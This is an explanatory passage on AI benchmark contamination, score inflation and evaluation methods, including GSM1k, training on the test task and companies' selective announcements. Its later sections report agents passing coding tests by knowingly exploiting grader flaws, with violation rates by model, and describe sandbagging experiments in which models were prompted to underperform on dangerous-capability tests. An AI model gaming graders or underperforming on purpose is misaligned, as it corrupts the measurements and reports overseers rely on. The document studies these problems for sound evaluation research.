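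Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a test with a known rate of false alarms. The questions in a benchmark file are often in no particular order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to expect question 412 to follow question 411, but a model that trained on it may. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds the whole file in its published order, then shuffle the questions m times and repeat the calculation. If the model finds k of the shuffled versions more probable than the published one, the p-value is

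(k + 1) / (m + 1).

If a model assigns none of 99 shuffled versions of a test file a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is 1/100, meaning a model that had never seen the file would give such a result only 1% of the time. A faster version of the test splits the file into sections and, in each one, compares the log-probability of the published order with the average for shuffled orders.

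The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many companies withhold. It also misses test questions that were reworded or copied only rarely. When the researchers deliberately contaminated a model, the method detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. They found little sign of contamination in well-known open models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model tested except one. Some of those results may be false alarms, because one of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that was not trained on it will assign the published order a higher probability.

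It has become harder for outsiders to detect whether current models were trained on test questions. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that asks a model for the next token of a document, then asks again after showing it similar documents from the same dataset. The extra documents usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but can disrupt the model's recall of text it has memorized. On 11 older open models with known training data, the method gave a dataset the model had seen a higher score than one it hadn't about 95% of the time. It doesn't need the model's token probabilities and takes at most 3,200 requests (two at each of 16 positions in 100 documents).

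Results reported in November 2026 for five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were all unclear. The two Claude models mostly replied like a chatbot instead of continuing the text. With the others, text they had very probably trained on scored about the same as text from 2026. The method did not rate MMLU as more familiar than the new text for any of the five, although MMLU has been on the web since 2020. That is more likely a failure of the method than a sign of clean training data, because strong models already predict most text so well that the extra documents seldom change their predictions.

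### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Evaluators don't need to know what a model has seen if they write a new test just like the old one. If the model does worse on the new test and the two are equally hard, its old score was inflated. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade school math word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

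To build GSM1k, Scale AI hired people to write 2,108 problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale AI dropped any problem on which the answers disagreed. After a further check, it removed more problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

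GSM8K and GSM1k seem equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
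| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

The standard error of the drop is about two points for Yi-6B-Chat and one point for GPT-4o, so the large drops are real. The scores of the strongest models of the time barely dropped. Even the models with the most inflated scores could solve many new problems, so they had not simply memorized answers. But differences of a few points depend on the prompt. With another standard prompt, Llama 3 8B's drop shrank to 2.3 points, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

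The strongest models may have scored about as well on the new problems because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of inflation, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems, so memorizing every GSM8K answer could have added only about seven points to its score. GSM1k therefore shows that GPT-4o's GSM8K score was about right, but not that its training data was clean.

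A drop in score doesn't prove that the questions leaked. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd dropped by 7.2 points even though it didn't assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have collected very similar practice problems, or it may have learned the solutions indirectly from another model that graded its work during training. Llemma, a mathematics model, showed almost no score inflation even though its published training data included a few GSM8K problems.

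A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of training on test questions and their answers. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options. The right option depended on an arbitrary code, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each of two models, giving each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared them on the same tasks. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and by almost as much when the task was reworded. These figures can't be used to correct published scores, because the training repeated each record 32 times and real test questions can also be solved by reasoning.

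GSM1k provides more direct evidence for a particular test, but it cost about $180,000, or $150 per problem, including checks. Questions that only specialists can write would cost far more.

### Marker strings, secret tests and renewal

The easiest defence is a marker string, a long random code that a benchmark's creators put in every file. Developers can search for the code and drop any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included one of those documents. BIG-bench uses such a string, but OpenAI still found in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training data, and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. The marker works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't help them find questions that were copied without the code.

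Keeping the test secret doesn't depend on developers' filters, but it stops fewer kinds of leakage than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five ways in which a model can get information that gives away the answer, and argue that secrecy blocks only the first:

| What the model gets | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, even reworded | An MMLU question on a web page | Keeping the test secret |
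| The document behind the question | The published case report used to write a private medical question | Questions that combine several sources |
| The outcome | A forecasting question about an election held before training ended | Questions about events that are still undecided |
| The pattern | Thousands of word problems built like the one in the test | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
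| The answer, during the test | A bug fix stored in the project's history | Blocking access and reading the agent's logs |

Whether the middle three categories count as cheating depends on what the test is for. A doctor who has read the relevant case reports is well prepared, and a model that remembers them may be just as useful. Its score is misleading only if people take it as evidence that the model worked out the diagnosis. The categories are also hard to apply. Two people outside the team used them to classify published evaluation reports, and their agreement was mostly low.

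Some evaluators publish only part of a test. Google's FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stick to a given document, makes half of its items public. Outsiders can see what the questions are like, and a model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. But the evaluators still have to send the private half to the companies whose models they test.

Other benchmarks update their questions regularly. LiveBench adds questions based on recent sources, such as news articles and research papers, and keeps the latest batch private. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new programming contest problems, so evaluators can limit a model's score to problems published after its training data ended. Both can release old questions for inspection, unlike a permanently secret test.

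Renewing a benchmark requires a steady supply of new material and a team willing to keep working on it, and many subjects have nothing like a weekly programming contest. Scores from different months are also hard to compare unless the evaluators rerun the older models. New contest problems may follow familiar patterns, so even a recent problem may not require new thinking.

### The case for competitions

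Sculley and colleagues go further and argue that the field should treat competitions as its standard of rigour. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They reason that people want to know how a language model handles new tasks, and nobody can guarantee that a published question is new to a model trained on much of the web. They therefore propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Under that rule, repeating an old test is no longer a reliable way to check a result, but they would give up exact repetition to keep the questions new.

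In a competition, all entrants face the new task at the same time, so the comparison is finished before the questions can spread. Kaggle can also run the entries on its own machines without internet access. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before laboratories had found out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. In another, mathematicians wrote new olympiad problems. The Konwinski Prize froze the entries for three months and then tested them on software bugs reported in the meantime.

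Competitions still leak in other ways. For a contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers added artificial signals to real recordings but stored them at a slightly lower numerical precision, which made them identifiable. The paper argues that thousands of competitors soon find such faults and tell each other. That is plausible, but it works only for contests that attract many competitors.

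The larger difficulty is that companies with the strongest closed models would have to let someone else run them on isolated machines, which most are unlikely to accept. A model released a week after the deadline also gets no comparable score. Sculley and colleagues accept that each result describes one moment, so they want researchers to combine results from many contests, as medical researchers combine trials. That would help a scientist comparing methods more than a company that has to choose a model this month. New questions can also be flawed. The Konwinski Prize used new bugs, but it graded fixes with tests taken from the projects themselves, which could still reject good fixes.

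### Supervised exams and the problem of trust

PeerBench, a shared exam proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, would use new secret questions in each round of about a month. Contributors deposit money that they can lose for misconduct. Each one writes questions and a scoring method, publishes a hash of them so that any later change can be detected, and runs the questions on models released before the writing began. A public source of random numbers then determines which questions are disclosed. Other contributors rerun these and check whether the answers match. At the end of the round, all contributors publish everything, and nobody uses those questions again.

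Wohnig and colleagues keep retired questions available for practice to answer the objection that researchers need open tests. They leave how to combine the scores to future work, and they acknowledge that discarding every question after one use is wasteful. At GSM1k's price, replacing a test of that size every month would cost over $2 million a year. The full proposal calls for sealed machines, but the prototype lets contributors query models that stay on their developers' servers. Developers gain nothing by saving single-use questions for the next round, but using each question only once doesn't prove which model answered it.

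In all these schemes, keeping the questions secret makes them harder to inspect. Outsiders can check every item in a public test, but developers can train on it. A hidden test is less likely to leak, but outsiders have to trust its keeper to write sound questions, grade every model in the same way and give nobody an early look. That trust can be misplaced, as with FrontierMath, where some problems were faulty and OpenAI had access to its questions. Publishing the questions later lets outsiders catch mistakes, but by then buyers and officials may already have acted on the scores.

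## How developers optimise for scores

Developers know that people act on scores, and they can raise a score without seeing the test's questions. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular in 1997. Goodhart's law, as people now call it, is that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people gain from raising it. With benchmarks, this can happen in at least four ways.

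A developer can raise a model's reported score by publishing only its best run. Suppose a model averages 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes the highest score, that score will average about 81.2%, although the model is no better. Testing many private variants on Arena has a similar effect.

Narrow training mainly changes how a model handles one question format. A model may correctly state that plants absorb carbon dioxide but still be poor at matching that answer to the letter C in a multiple-choice test. Training on thousands of multiple-choice questions would raise its biology score without teaching it any biology.

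A developer who concentrates on what the tests cover may neglect everything else. If a coding test checks only whether a program works, a model can top the ranking with code too tangled to maintain. Tests also rarely cover judgement about what to build. *SLR-Eval* (2026) looks at the 26 public coding benchmarks that six companies reported in 39 model releases over the year to October 2026. In 24 of the benchmarks, every task specifies in advance what the program must do, and none of the 26 public descriptions mentions tasks where the model must judge whether that behaviour makes sense. A model would get no credit for warning a shop that its new refund rule let customers claim twice.

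An agent can also earn the point without doing the task. If the task is to book the cheapest flight but the grader checks only that a booking exists, the agent can book any flight and pass.

How much damage this does depends on the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple case,

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is what people really want and ξ is the difference between them. If ξ follows a bell curve, the damage is limited. Suppose models' true abilities also follow one, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. A model that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, 10 × 4² / (4² + 2²) = 8 points better than average. The score exaggerates, but the top scorer is still a good choice.

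Choosing the top scorer gives worse results when huge scoring errors are more common than exceptional ability. Suppose most models have accurate scores between 60% and 80%, and a few mediocre ones reach 95% by satisfying a faulty grader. Anyone who picks the top scorer will get a mediocre model. In the mathematical version of this case, higher scores among the top scorers are even associated with lower ability.

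### Who acts on a score

Developers' main incentive to optimise for scores is that people respond to them. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan wrote that people use announced scores to decide which companies are ahead, and often to choose a model. Chan works on evaluations but did not survey buyers, so this is a researcher's impression.

Journalists also respond to benchmark scores. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 with strong benchmark results, one headline repeated the company's claim of "near-human" ability. According to The Decoder, a model called IQuest-Coder attracted wide attention in the first days after its release, before people learned that a bug in the test had let the model read existing solutions.

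The evidence about investors is less direct. Eriksson and colleagues cite several works that describe benchmarks as part of companies' marketing to customers and investors, and executives have quoted MMLU scores to shareholders. Companies evidently expect investors to care, but this evidence doesn't show how much money a higher score brings in.

Employees probably respond to scores most often, because they use them in everyday decisions. Researchers who choose training text, for example, typically try a selection, train models on it, check the benchmark scores and adjust the selection, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple. If they always keep the text that raises MMLU scores, their models will gradually come to suit MMLU, even if nobody intends to game the test. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's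 dilemma*, argues that the methods for raising scores are expensive but much clearer than the methods for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) investigated why newer models were beating older ones. They tested 56 open base models on MMLU and GSM8K, the school word problems. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants.

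A larger training run normally produces a better model, so the researchers had to allow for its size. They estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each run as

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

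accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N.

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point where models start to beat that score, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team chose that month because developers began to report training that resembled the tests around then. Some had mixed questions and answers into the training text. Google and Meta had chosen the training text for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive trials on benchmarks. Moving the date by a few months didn't change the findings.

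To test whether such preparation explained the newer models' lead, the researchers trained every model on the same material before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, often from scores no better than guessing, while the newer ones improved little. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

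The researchers also reproduced the lead by giving copies of older models the practice. The copies beat the originals by about as much as newer models had beaten older ones, and the gap closed once the originals were given the same practice.

Changing the format of the questions could also make the lead appear or disappear. Harnesses normally score ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) by the probabilities of full answers, without showing the model any lettered options. The researchers rewrote both tests in MMLU's lettered style, and ran MMLU without the letters:

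| Test | Lead of newer models at equal compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | over 7 points |
| MMLU, full answers | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, full answers | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, lettered options | large, similar to MMLU |
| All three with lettered options, after equal practice | small, not significant |

The newer models seem to have been better at lettered questions without knowing much more. If they had mainly memorised MMLU's answers, they should have kept some of their lead when the letters were removed. Training on the test task differs from contamination because a model can practise a kind of task on thousands of questions without seeing any from the test.

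Preparing a model for a benchmark is not necessarily cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal. Preparing a model becomes misleading when people credit a better design for a score that came from more preparation.

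Few users need a model that is good at picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so the MMLU lead meant little to them. But a model that learned to solve word problems by practising them can still solve them, so the 19-point lead on GSM8K may have been useful to users even though it was poor evidence of a better training method.

The study also measured only one kind of progress, which is what models achieve for a given amount of compute. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which had similar training compute but nearly nine times as many parameters, so the newer model is much cheaper to run. Rankings were less robust. When all models were given equal practice, their rank on GSM8K changed by an average of 7.7 places, and one model moved 21.

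### What companies choose to announce

A company that announces a model chooses the tests, the settings and the competing models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that people can favour their own model by picking which competitors to include, rerunning the tests on those competitors themselves and reporting only some benchmarks.

In the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was built to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". No benchmark in the announcements tested for bias or for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. Companies usually put such results in separate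 technical documents, which fewer people see.

Readers often can't tell why a score is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of two models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, whose developers report no GPQA Diamond score. The developers may never have run the test, or they may have left out a result they disliked.

Chan's examples from 2024 show how much test settings and the choice of rival models can matter. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, compared with 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o had worked through each question in steps, but the other models in the comparison had not. Without the steps, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed how it had tested GPT-4o but didn't make clear that it had used a different method for the other models.

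Anthropic had earlier compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo was already available. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. Even so, Chan found Opus slightly better in practice, so it may have been the better model despite the flattering comparison.

The problem persists. In early September 2026, published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted this ranking and complained that such scores come with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools used.

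On tests of dangerous abilities, a low score makes a model look safer. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI studied whether it helped people plan a biological attack, and divided the work into five parts. OpenAI reported no significant effect after applying a correction meant for five unrelated experiments, which made the standard for significance five times stricter. Chan argues that the parts belonged to one task and that their combined effect was significant. Eriksson and colleagues also warn that developers could deliberately understate a model's ability, perhaps to avoid regulation, which is known as "sandbagging". They cite experiments in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general scores. These experiments show that sandbagging is possible, but they don't show that any company has done it.

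The scores that companies do publish seem mostly accurate. Epoch AI compared announced GPQA Diamond scores for models from eight developers with its own runs and found no significant differences. One of the eight scores came from an outside evaluator. Six of the other seven were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. Epoch's standard errors were two to three points, so its comparison makes large exaggeration on this test unlikely but could easily miss a habit of publishing the better of two runs.

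### Passing without doing the work

An accurate score can still include points that an agent did not earn. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to review 3,810 agent runs that had passed their tests. They counted a pass as a confirmed violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly exploited a flaw in a way that bore on its grade. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the rates were:

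| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

These rates cover only selected tasks that the models passed, and a task counted if even one of several attempts contained a violation. The runs also used different set-ups, some of which gave agents more opportunities than others. The rates therefore can't measure how inclined each model is to exploit flaws. They also depend on the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

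In a small check of the reviewing method, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves and agreed on 31. The language models gave the same label on all 31, but these were presumably the clearer cases. The researchers also work at Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, although the high rates don't make the benchmark look good.

The low rates for the newest models are encouraging, but on a flawed test, good behaviour can lower a model's score. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5 in this comparison, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the newer model was worse at programming, and a developer who trained models to maximise that score would have rewarded the violations.

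### Telling real gains from test-specific ones

Preparing for tests can also build broad skills, as the Apple researchers found when they trained more than 500 small models. For each benchmark, they trained models on web pages similar to its practice questions, after removing text that overlapped with the test questions. When they targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, their models needed about half the compute to match models trained on a strong existing selection of text, but their broader abilities suffered.

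The researchers then trained models on pages that resembled 39 other benchmarks and tested them on the original ten. These models still matched or beat those trained on existing selections of pages. Preparing a model for a wide range of tests seems to help it on new ones too, while preparing it for a few popular tests is riskier.

Gains also tend to appear on many benchmarks at once, which would be odd if developers had only learned each one's quirks. But benchmarks can share a quirk, such as lettered answer options, so gains are more convincing evidence of real improvement when they appear both on multiple-choice exams and on long tasks graded in a different way.

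Unequal preparation may also make benchmarks disagree about which models are better. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) found that benchmarks of similar skills often rank models differently, but that the rankings agree much better after every model has had the same practice. Hardt now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

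Giving models equal practice can also separate one kind of gain from another. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and several versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel first taught every model the format, using one question with a known answer. Each model then tried the test questions repeatedly, without the answer key, and got a reward whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often.

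After this practice the gap almost vanished, which suggests that most of the extra training had familiarised the models with the task without improving their reasoning. Only a version trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead. The result held on questions left out of the practice, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions. But the 27-point gap came from different papers with different settings, which may explain some of it, and much larger models might behave differently.

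The right check depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 12 points on a coding test. A company considering the new model should look for a similar lead on tasks that someone else wrote after its training ended, in another format and with another grader. If the lead shrinks to two points, most of the gain was probably specific to the original test. A researcher who wants to know whether the new design is better should instead train both models on the same practice tasks and see whether the lead remains. The new model could pass the company's check and fail the researcher's if it writes better code only because it had more practice. Outsiders usually can't train closed models, so they have to test them on new tasks and read enough of the models' work to see how they earned their points.
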